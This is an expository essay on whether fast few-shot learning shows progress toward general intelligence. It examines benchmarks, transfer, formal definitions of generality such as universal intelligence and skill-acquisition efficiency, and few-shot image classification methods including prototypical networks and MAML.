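# Does fast learning on narrow tasks show progress toward general intelligence? Few-shot tests, transfer tests and benchmarks as measures of generality

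## From a score on one task to a claim about general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people across the whole range of mental work. Narrow AI does one kind of thing, such as playing chess or reading postcodes. Researchers have no direct measure of generality, so they give systems specific tests and draw conclusions from the results. Much of this reasoning relies on two kinds of result. One is a top score on a well-known test, and the other is fast learning, where a system picks up a new skill from a few examples.

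Fast learning gets special weight as evidence of general intelligence because people are good at it. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers have long considered it an important aspect of human intelligence. Older machine-learning systems were bad at it, and some researchers took this as evidence that people learn by rapidly building models from prior knowledge, not just by matching patterns. Large language models later proved good at it too. Fast learning alone does not establish that AI has come closer to general intelligence, although sometimes that conclusion is right.

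### Tasks, tests and training

A task consists of a set of inputs, a set of allowed outputs and a rule for scoring them. In English-to-French translation, the inputs are English sentences, the outputs are French sentences, and the rule compares each output with a reference translation. A benchmark, such as the language test suite SuperGLUE, is a fixed collection of tasks with a metric for comparing systems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) says benchmarks have driven much of the field's progress because every team faces the same test and can easily rerun it.

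Developers pretrain a language model by training a large neural network on a vast body of text, usually to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further by training the model on one task. To make a translator, for example, a developer would train the pretrained model on pairs of English and French sentences. Fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

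Few-shot learning uses a few examples of a task, one-shot learning uses one, and zero-shot learning uses only an instruction. Brown and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI tested all three on their model GPT-3 by changing what they put in the prompt, without updating the model's weights. One few-shot prompt contained an instruction to translate English into French, a few word pairs, and then "cheese =>", which the model had to complete. Few-shot prompts typically included 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit. Researchers call this use of examples in the prompt in-context learning.

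Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on performance or learning speed in another. If training on French helps a model learn Italian faster, that is near transfer, between similar tasks. If training on French also made the model better at arithmetic, that would be far transfer.

A held-out test uses items that neither the system nor its developers see before scoring. Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, is one example. According to *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019), researchers typically train on 30 alphabets and test on the other 20, so that no test character comes from an alphabet the system has practised on. A test is contaminated when its items appear in the training data. If a model's pretraining text includes a web page with the questions and answers of a trivia test, the model can score well by recall. Brown and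 colleagues searched for such overlaps and found little effect on most of their datasets. They suspected inflated scores on a few, and either withheld those results or marked them with an asterisk.

### Three claims in one inference

The sentence "it learned this quickly, so AI is nearer to general intelligence" combines the claims that the learning was fast even counting earlier training (speed), that the task was new to the system (novelty), and that the ability extends to other kinds of task (breadth). Any one of these can be false while the others are true.

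How fast a system learns depends on whether we measure time or experience. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves and the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours. The full nine-hour run took 44 million games. If the games accumulated evenly over the training steps, AlphaZero played about 19 million of them before it passed Stockfish. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 5,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero's learning was therefore fast when measured in hours, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games, but slow when measured in games. When a language model learns a task from ten examples in a prompt, its pretraining also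 counts as experience.

It is hard to check whether a task is new to a model. A model that translates "cheese" into French after three examples was almost certainly pretrained on text that included French. Keeping the test items out of the training data does not fully solve the problem, because developers can build their own knowledge of a task into the system. Chollet therefore separates situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers. His example is an engineer who studies one type of IQ puzzle, works out the solution and writes it into a program. The program then solves puzzles it has never processed before by applying the engineer's solution.

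A system can learn a new task quickly and still lack breadth. It might learn any unfamiliar letter from one drawing but be unable to do anything else. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists learning from limited data and generalizing to situations unlike the training data as separate open problems, both of which an AGI would have to solve. Researchers could make progress on one without making progress on the other.

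### What counts as one task

The breadth claim involves counting tasks, and the count depends on where the tester draws the line between one task and the next. Omniglot, for example, contains 1,623 characters, each drawn by 20 people. In a common form of the test, the system sees one drawing of each of several unfamiliar characters, then has to identify which of those characters a different person has drawn.

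*Learning to Learn with Indispensable Connections* (2023) treats each character as a separate class, with 1,200 for training and 423 for testing. Suppose a system passes a test that uses five of those 423 characters at a time. If the task is "recognize this new character", the system has learned 423 new tasks, each from a single example. If the task is to tell apart a particular set of five characters, there are about 110 billion tasks, the number of ways to choose five from 423. If the task is "recognize characters from any alphabet", there is only one, which the system learned during training and applied in the test. The network, the drawings and the score are the same under all three descriptions, but the system looks like a learner of many tasks under the first two and a specialist under the third.

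The last description fits better, because so little varies from one character to the next. The inputs are always small black-and-white drawings, the output is always a choice among them, and the scoring rule never changes. A system that recognizes a character may also be unable to do anything else with it. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviews the five tasks that were set when the collection was released: recognizing a character, breaking it down into pen strokes, drawing new examples of it, inventing further characters for its alphabet, and inventing characters from scratch. People can do all five, but the networks that researchers had trained for recognition could do only the first.

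The boundary also affects how a system compares with people. Other researchers had reported a low error rate for a prototypical network, a type of network designed for few-shot recognition, when the choices came from different alphabets. Lake and colleagues retrained this type of network, tested it on choices from the same alphabet, and compared the results:

| Version of the test | Character classes in training | Network's error rate |
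|---|---|---|
| Choices from different alphabets | 4,800 | 4.0% |
| Choices from the same alphabet | 964 | 13.7% |
| Choices from the same alphabet, enlarged training set | 3,856 | 6.0% |

People made errors in at most 4.5% of trials when all the choices came from the same alphabet. Someone who takes the task to be telling characters apart and reads only the top row could report that the network matched people. But the network made three times as many errors on the version that people took, with the original training set. Much of that difference comes from the training data, since the gap shrinks to 6.0% against 4.0% when the two training sets are of similar size.

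### Chess, Go and the first-step fallacy

Researchers learned from board games to distrust the claim that skill at one task shows broad ability. In the 1970s many of them thought that chess required the whole of rational thought, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, so a machine would need all those abilities to beat the best human player. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with rules that experts had tuned by hand. Chollet writes that the researchers had learned how to build a chess program, and that neither this knowledge nor the program carried over to anything except similar board games.

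The mistake came from an inference that works well for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays at a high level must have learned it through a general capacity to learn, and will have used that capacity to learn much else. A program can reach the same level without such a capacity, because developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's phrase, by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. No one can tell from the score how much of the skill came from these sources.

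AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, seemed different from Deep Blue because it had learned much of its play. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that the version that faced Lee had trained for several months. Its descendant AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one algorithm and nearly identical settings, so its method was general in a way that Deep Blue's was not. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the chess copy could not play Go. In 2019, Chollet wrote that he knew of no application of AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games.

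The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long before described the error of reading such successes as movement toward general intelligence, which he called the first-step fallacy. He took the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had seen machine translation researchers solve many problems in the first years and conclude that a working system was close. They had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Dreyfus thought researchers throughout the field saw their work as moving gradually along a continuum toward AI, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as ...". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

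Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) restated the argument for the era of deep learning. The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She shows how often people have announced a first step, as they did with Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thinks the unexpected obstacle on the supposed continuum has always been common sense.

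The argument shows that an early success does not prove that an approach will lead to general intelligence, but a particular success may still be progress toward it. The monkey's case is clear only because everyone knows that climbing higher will never get it past the top of the tree. To use the analogy against an AI system, a critic has to identify a limit the system cannot pass. "Common sense" is one answer, but it is vague and hard to test until someone specifies which tasks require it.

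Some recent papers still treat intelligence as a continuum. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places human-level AI and what might follow it along a "continuum of machine intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on an earlier Google DeepMind framework that treats intelligence as continuous but multidimensional, and that requires generality as well as high capability. This version accommodates much of Dreyfus's objection, since a better chess program can advance along one dimension without advancing along the others. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) goes further, setting out 23 constraints on general intelligence and arguing that meeting one is not, by itself, progress on the others. That may be correct conceptually, but it leaves open whether a single training method could, in practice, make progress on many of them at once.

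### One set of weights, many tasks

Large pretrained models are the obvious candidates for such a method. In a forum comment on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2021) accepted that people underestimate the gap between tasks with near-infinite data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little data. But Ngo thought it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence, because few-shot learning is important.

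The objection from chess and Go does not carry over to a system like GPT-3, which nobody retrained between tests. Brown and colleagues ran one set of weights on 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy and on other tests. The tasks included translation, trivia, unscrambling words, three-digit arithmetic and using a made-up word after seeing its definition once. GPT-3 sometimes matched systems fine-tuned for a single benchmark, but it struggled on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. Even so, Deep Blue could not have attempted any of these tasks, and AlphaZero would have needed a new training run for each one.

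One could still describe all of GPT-3's tests as a single task, "continue this text", just as one can describe all of Omniglot as "recognize characters from any alphabet". This is less convincing for GPT-3, because adding numbers and translating a sentence require different knowledge and different operations, while Omniglot characters differ only in shape.

So GPT-3's results support the breadth claim, at least within text, but they are weaker evidence of fast learning. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as the prompt would hold. The examples added about seven percentage points, so most of the score did not depend on them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. *The Prompt Report* (2024)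 notes that practitioners often use the term when a model appears to be learning a new task, although the term does not require this. Brown and colleagues had left the question open in a footnote, defining in-context learning to include both learning a task from scratch in the prompt and recognizing a pattern from training.

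## Formal definitions of generality and what they say about fast learning

GPT-3's test results were better evidence of breadth than of fast learning. How much either should count depends on the definition of generality, and several researchers have written formal definitions as formulas. These formulas differ most in how they treat what a system knew before the test, so the same few-shot success can count fully under one and almost not at all under another.

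### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their setting an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. Writing π for the agent and μ for the environment, they defined universal intelligence as

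Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the sum.

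Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

The chess computer Deep Blue scores so low because of the weights. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits. Perfect chess then adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score, or about 10^(−301). A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward can earn an expected reward of 0.01 in some environment whose shortest description takes 20 bits, which adds about 10^(−8). Legg and Hutter therefore ranked such a learner above Deep Blue.

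Fast learning raises an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because an agent that takes longer to find the right actions usually collects less reward. But the agent has to learn fast in many environments for this to matter, and the measure does not penalise earlier training. Legg and Hutter considered only behaviour, so they would have given full credit to an impossibly large table of precomputed answers if it worked across enough environments.

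No algorithm can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter presented it as a definition rather than a test. They suggested sampling environments at random and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) later worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

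The dependence on a reference machine is harder to repair. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but an environment's weight is 2^-K, so that constant can change the weight by a large factor. For example, one could build a machine on which the one-bit program "0" describes chess and every other program is the usual one with a "1" in front. Chess would then have a weight of one half, and every other environment would have half its former weight. Deep Blue would score about a half from chess alone, and the table-keeping learner could hardly match that from all the other environments combined.

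Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers restricting the choice to "natural" machines, but finds that this only moves the problem, because judging which machines are natural requires another reference machine.

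Other critics object to the weighting itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights.

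### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet rejected the attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale, and made prior knowledge count against a system. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. For each task, the tester sets a skill level θ that counts as solving it and a value ω for reaching that level. The formula is

Intelligence = average over tasks in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

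C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback the system meets while training on the task. Pr(C) is that curriculum's probability, and the sum includes only curricula that bring the system to level θ. A system that succeeds only some of the time therefore scores lower. GD is generalization difficulty, P is priors and E is experience.

The scope is the set of tasks that the tester values and the system can learn. Because the formula averages over the scope, learning more kinds of task does not by itself raise the score. A system that learned new letters very efficiently but could learn nothing else might score well over a scope made up of letters. To address this, Chollet requires any two systems being compared to share a scope. The score therefore measures efficiency, and breadth is accounted for through the choice of tasks.

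Chollet expresses generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E) as shares of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share already contained in the system when training on the task begins. Knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to P. Experience is the total relevant information in the training data, counting at each step only what is new to the system. A repeated lesson therefore adds to E only when the system still needs the repetition, as a slow learner does.

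Generalization difficulty compares the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly with the shortest one that does well enough on the test. It is the share of the test program that one would still have to write, given the training program and everything in the system at the start. Chollet's prose describes it as the share already explained by that starting material, but his formula gives the share left unexplained. In his example, points on a line are labelled true or false, and the training points are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but fails on a new point at −0.1, which is labelled true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

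The following example uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact. Two systems see the same ten examples of a task and reach the same passing score. One has had little earlier training, and the other has had a great deal, much of it relevant. Both learn everything useful the first time they see it, and both arrive at the shortest solution, which is 1,000 bits long.

| | Little earlier training | Much earlier training |
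|---|---|---|
| Solution already in the system (P) | 100 bits, 0.10 | 800 bits, 0.80 |
| Solution learned from the ten examples (E) | 900 bits, 0.90 | 200 bits, 0.20 |
| Solution missing from the simplest fit to the examples, given what the system began with (GD) | 400 bits, 0.40 | 50 bits, 0.05 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Chollet's formula gives the lightly trained system eight times as much credit as the other, although the two look equally fast if we compare only the ten examples and the final score. P and E add up to 1 in both columns because together they must account for the whole solution. The entire gap therefore comes from GD, which is lower for the second system because its earlier training left it little to generalize. A system that began with the complete solution would have a GD of zero and receive no credit.

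Under the formula, how much pretraining counts against a model depends on the task. A language model pretrained on French text starts a French test with high priors, but the same text may add little to its priors for a puzzle with invented rules. Fast learning on the puzzle would then count for much more than fast learning on the French test.

### What testers can measure

Testers can list the tasks, set the skill level, record the score and count the examples, but they cannot calculate P, E or GD, which, like K, depend on the length of a shortest program. Chollet thought it generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors and listing the priors that a test assumes.

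Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes. Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzle tests around a few kinds of basic human knowledge, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a system takes to solve an unfamiliar environment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark of this kind may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) builds a family of artificial tasks from combinations of rules. Choosing which rules to withhold from training, and how many, controls the difficulty and makes it possible to measure generalization, but only within that family.

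Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, tried to replace every term in Chollet's formula with something computable. In their test, a system reads a task in English, such as searching Google and saving the results, and writes a program in the form of a diagram of connected steps. The researchers compare the diagram with a reference solution. The distance between two diagrams runs from 0 for identical programs to 1 for programs with nothing in common. Their g-index is the average over test tasks of

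√( exp(12θ) × Σ W × GD / (ρ + E) )

θ is 1 minus the distance between the system's program and the reference solution. The sum runs over the domains, or groups of similar tasks, in the training set. W shrinks as a domain contributes more training examples, E is the logarithm of the computation used in training, and ρ stands for priors. GD is exp(10Ω), where Ω is the distance from the reference solution to the nearest training program in that domain.

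Venkatasubramanian and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on 16 domains. The smallest, a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights, came first with 7,903 points. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights, came second with 6,421. It performed slightly worse than the smallest model (0.682 against 0.697) after about 70 times as much computation in fine-tuning. A larger GPT-2 model performed best (0.708) and used less computation than GPT-Neo, but it ranked third because the penalty for training on twice as many examples outweighed its better performance.

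These figures are weak evidence about general intelligence. All four models had been pretrained, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues treated the knowledge from pretraining as the same small constant for each. The ranking therefore penalizes models for fine-tuning but not for the far larger training that came before it. The tests also required little generalization, since the average distance between training and test programs was only 0.09.

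Summing over domains creates another problem. A domain at a distance of 0.09 contributes a GD of about 2.5, but an unrelated domain at 0.9 contributes about 8,100. Most of a model's credit for generalizing can therefore come from training domains unrelated to the task, even though the model may have relied on a close match in another domain. Using only the nearest domain would fix this. No similar fix exists for ρ, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues say it is unclear how to compare a pretrained model with one trained from scratch.

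### Capability and generality as separate measures

A high average can hide failures on easy tasks. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues dealt with this by separating an agent's capability from its generality, an approach that Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, also adopt. It begins with a curve, ψ(h), that gives the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Three quantities follow from it:

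Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread: S = √( 2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ² )

Generality: Γ = 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve. Spread is zero when the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and it grows as the agent solves harder tasks while failing easier ones.

Suppose two agents face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. Agent A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while agent B solves half of the tasks at every difficulty. Both have a capability of 5, and both would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty. For agent A, the integral of h × ψ(h) is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and generality is infinite. For agent B, the integral is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and generality is 0.2. Agent A has higher generality because it reliably solves easy tasks, whereas agent B fails half of them.

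The curve does not show why agent B fails. Agent B might have mastered half of the subjects and know nothing about the others, or it might have an even chance of success on every task. Most people would call the first a specialist and the second an unreliable generalist, but both have the same curve. The result also depends on how testers rank difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head is very hard if difficulty means the share of people who fail, but easy if it means the number of steps a computer needs.

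Neither measure includes learning speed. To include it, a tester can define each task as learning something from ten examples and rank the tasks by how hard they are to learn. High generality would then mean that the system reliably learns everything below a certain difficulty, which is much closer to the breadth claim than one impressive few-shot result is.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

All of these measures depend on someone's choice of tasks or weights, and the no-free-lunch theorem explains why they must. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states the theorem informally: without strong assumptions, no single algorithm can solve all problems well. Suppose a learner sees the "yes" or "no" labels of two pictures out of four and has to predict the other two. The remaining pair can be labelled in four ways. If all four are equally likely, any prediction gets one label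 right on average, so a sophisticated learner does no better than one that always answers "yes".

The no free lunch theorem assumes that every labelling is equally likely, so the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to that structure. Legg and Hutter gave a similar reply to critics who used the theorem against universal intelligence, saying that it did not apply because they had not weighted all environments equally.

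The theorem therefore allows one learner to beat another on every task that people care about, but it rules out ranking learners without any assumption about which tasks matter. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments, Chollet favours tasks relevant to humans, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues chose 16 kinds of computer task. A claim that fast learning shows progress toward generality also requires a choice of which tasks matter.

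### Should adaptability replace generality?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem to argue that the field should give up generality as a goal. In their view, humans are not general either, because evolution fitted them to a narrow range of tasks. People seem general to themselves because they don't notice the tasks they can't do. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming instead for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure such a system by how fast it learns new skills.

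Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, because the two sides mean different things by "general". Learning speed is irrelevant to Hassabis and Musk's definition, which allows a learner as much time as it needs, but it matters a great deal when time and data are limited.

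The case against existing definitions is weaker than the case about humans. Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments. But universal intelligence is a scale, so it can rank systems that score far below the maximum. An agent also wouldn't have to divide its effort evenly among infinitely many environments, because simple environments carry most of the weight in the score.

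Goldfeder and colleagues describe their definition as most similar to Chollet's, but their proposed metric measures speed without his correction for priors. The two systems in the worked example would therefore tie, because they learned from the same ten examples. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants a useful system, since knowledge from earlier training is as good as any other. But the metric is a poor guide to how a system will cope with a task that its training did not cover.

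Goldfeder and colleagues also limit their target to tasks that have "utility", but they treat the definition of utility as largely separate from their argument and leave it to others. The no-free-lunch theorem makes that definition central, because the same system could look excellent or hopeless at adapting quickly to useful tasks, depending on which tasks the tester considers useful.

### Should evaluation drop "intelligence"?

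Dhar and colleagues want to keep the concept of generality but drop that of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind current testing: that AI systems should handle many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks captures what matters, and that a real property called intelligence produces the scores. Psychologists' general factor, a single statistical dimension behind many test scores, is often interpreted as such a property. They argue that evaluators need only the first assumption. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, but add that evaluators need the difficulty curve as well as this average.

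As evidence, they show that language models' results on ARC-AGI do not track their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This counts against treating a puzzle score as a summary of everything a model can do. It does not show which test is the worse measure of ability, since voters may also reward qualities that are largely unrelated to it.

The argument about average scores is sound, as agents A and B illustrate, but the formula that Dhar and colleagues use for spread does not do the job. They credit the idea to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, yet they calculate how far successes lie from their own mean difficulty, and not how far they depart from a clean cut-off. Applied to four agents on the same scale of 0 to 10, the two formulas give:

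| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread, original formula | Spread, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Everything up to 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.1 |

Since generality is 1 divided by spread, the version in the last column rates an agent that fails every easy task as highly as one that solves every easy task. It also rates the agent that solves everything as the least general of the four. The original formula avoids both results, so the proposal still works if evaluators return to that formula.

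Dhar and colleagues also offer a proof that testing on n tasks, with m items in each, shrinks the error in a model's estimated average in proportion to 1/√(nm). An earlier line of the proof contains a term that shrinks only with the number of tasks, and the final line drops it without justification. That term matters in practice because ten thousand questions drawn from five tasks will measure a model's scores on those five tasks precisely, but a claim about tasks in general would still rest on a sample of only five tasks.

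Even with these repairs, an average over a distribution of tasks predicts performance only on further tasks from the same distribution. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample, but someone must again decide what the sample should represent. The average may be enough for a company that knows what work it needs done. Predicting how a system will handle kinds of work outside the distribution requires evidence about how it learns, and the definition has no term for learning.

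## Few-shot image classification: fast learning within one family of tasks

Much of the research on few-shot learning between about 2015 and 2020 used image classification. Researchers usually trained their networks from scratch on a known set of images, so they could check where a network's fast learning came from. This is much harder to check for a model pretrained on a large part of the internet.

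### The N-way K-shot test

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) describe the standard test in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. The tester picks N classes that the network did not see in training and provides K labelled images of each, called support examples. The network must then classify further images from those classes, called query examples. One round is an episode. In a 5-way 1-shot episode, for instance, a network might get one photograph each of a frog, a boat, a cupcake, a phone and a dog, and then have to sort new photographs into those five classes. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/N, which is 20% for five classes and 5% for twenty. Testers average the results over many episodes, often 600.

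Most researchers in this period also trained their networks on episodes, an approach called meta-learning, or learning to learn. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on the query examples across thousands of small classification tasks built from the training classes. Finn and colleagues describe this as treating entire tasks as training examples. The test episodes contain new classes but come from the same distribution of tasks, with the same kind of images and usually the same form.

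### Prototypical networks

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed a simple method based on distances. A neural network f turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which one can think of as a point in space. For each class k, the method averages the embeddings of the K support examples to get a prototype:

c_k = (1/K) × Σ f(x)

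It then measures the squared distance d from the query's embedding to each prototype and converts the distances into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(−d(f(x), c_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(f(x), c_j))

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Two images of frogs have embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 0), so the frog prototype is (2, 0). Two images of boats have embeddings (0, 2) and (2, 2), so the boat prototype is (1, 2). A new image at (2, 1) has a squared distance of 1 from the frog prototype and 2 from the boat prototype. The formula gives "frog" a probability of 73%.

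Training adjusts the network so that images of the same class have similar embeddings. During a test episode, the network's weights stay fixed and the method only calculates averages and distances. Its ability to separate the new classes therefore depends entirely on the embedding learned in training.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on Omniglot and on mini-ImageNet, a collection of 100 classes of small colour photographs with 600 images per class. They trained on 64 of the mini-ImageNet classes, used 16 to monitor training and tested on the other 20. In episodes with five classes, accuracy was 49.4% with one example per class and 68.2% with five. On Omniglot it was 96.0% with one example per class, even though those episodes had 20 classes.

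### MAML

Finn and colleagues' method, model-agnostic meta-learning or MAML, does change the weights during a test. It looks for starting weights from which a few small adjustments are enough to learn a new task. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take the current starting weights θ and a batch of training tasks.
2. For each task, measure the error L on the support examples and adjust the weights to reduce it: θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L shows how the error changes with each weight, and α sets the size of the adjustment.
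3. Measure the error of the adjusted weights θ′ on the task's query examples.
4. Change the starting weights θ to reduce the total of those query errors.

Step 2 is called the inner loop and step 4 the outer loop. The outer loop selects starting weights for how well they work after adjustment, even if they work badly before it. For a test task, the tester runs only the inner loop on the support examples. On 5-way mini-ImageNet, MAML reached 48.7% accuracy with one example per class and 63.1% with five. Its 1-shot accuracy was close to that of prototypical networks.

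Finn and colleagues also tried MAML on a problem that clearly shows how it uses earlier training. Each task was to reproduce a sine wave from a few points, and the waves differed only in height and horizontal position. After training on many waves, the network could fit a new one from five points. Even when all five lay in one half of the range, it filled in the other half correctly. Five points alone cannot determine a curve, but the network could fill in the rest because every curve it had trained on was a sine wave. It would presumably have drawn a wave through points from a straight line too.

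### The original Omniglot experiment

Lake and colleagues used the harder, same-alphabet version of the test in their original Omniglot experiment, published in 2015, with 20-way 1-shot episodes. They compared people with neural networks and with their own model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program builds strokes from simple pen movements and the character from strokes. BPL learned about drawing in general from 964 characters in 30 background alphabets, using both finished images and recordings of people's pen movements.

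| Learner | Error, 30 background alphabets | Error, 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network (added in 2019) | 13.7% | 30.1% |

The 4.5% error rate for people is an upper limit, because they answered quickly and had no incentive to do well. A Siamese network from the same period reached 8.0% after training on an artificially enlarged set. The column for five alphabets is the fairer comparison, because most people know only one or a few alphabets. With only five alphabets for background training, the prototypical network made about seven times as many errors as BPL.

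BPL also did the other Omniglot tasks. When it drew new examples of a character, judges trying to tell its drawings from human ones were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance.

In their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues found that the field had mostly pursued one of the five tasks, one-shot classification, and often in easier versions. Some networks could generate characters, but nobody had tried all five tasks with a single new algorithm. The best result on the original classification test with the original training set was an error rate of 7.3%, from a network with more built-in structure than most. Another network reached 1.5%, but it was trained with four times as many classes and randomly distorted images. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) also notes that most published work used the easier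 version of the test, in which the choices come from different alphabets.

BPL is good evidence that a system can learn characters from very little data and use what it has learned in several ways. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because Lake and colleagues built assumptions about drawing into the model. In Chollet's terms, these are strong priors for handwriting, and they would be little help in telling a beagle from a terrier.

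### Rapid learning or feature reuse?

MAML seemed a better candidate for a general learning method because Finn and colleagues applied it to curves, photographs and simulated robots. But a network trained with MAML could succeed either because the inner loop rapidly changes how it represents images or because its starting weights already contain features that work for the new classes. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested which explanation was right by preventing parts of the network from changing.

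They distinguished the network's final layer, or head, which assigns images to classes, from the earlier layers, or body, which extract features. The head normally has to change because its first output may mean "dog" in one episode and "boat" in the next. They then compared several versions on 5-way mini-ImageNet:

| Version | What changes during the test | 1-shot accuracy | 5-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
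| MAML | Body and head | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| MAML with the body frozen at test time | Head | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| ANIL, which adapts only the head in training too | Head | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| NIL, which removes the head for the test | Nothing | 48.0% | 62.2% |
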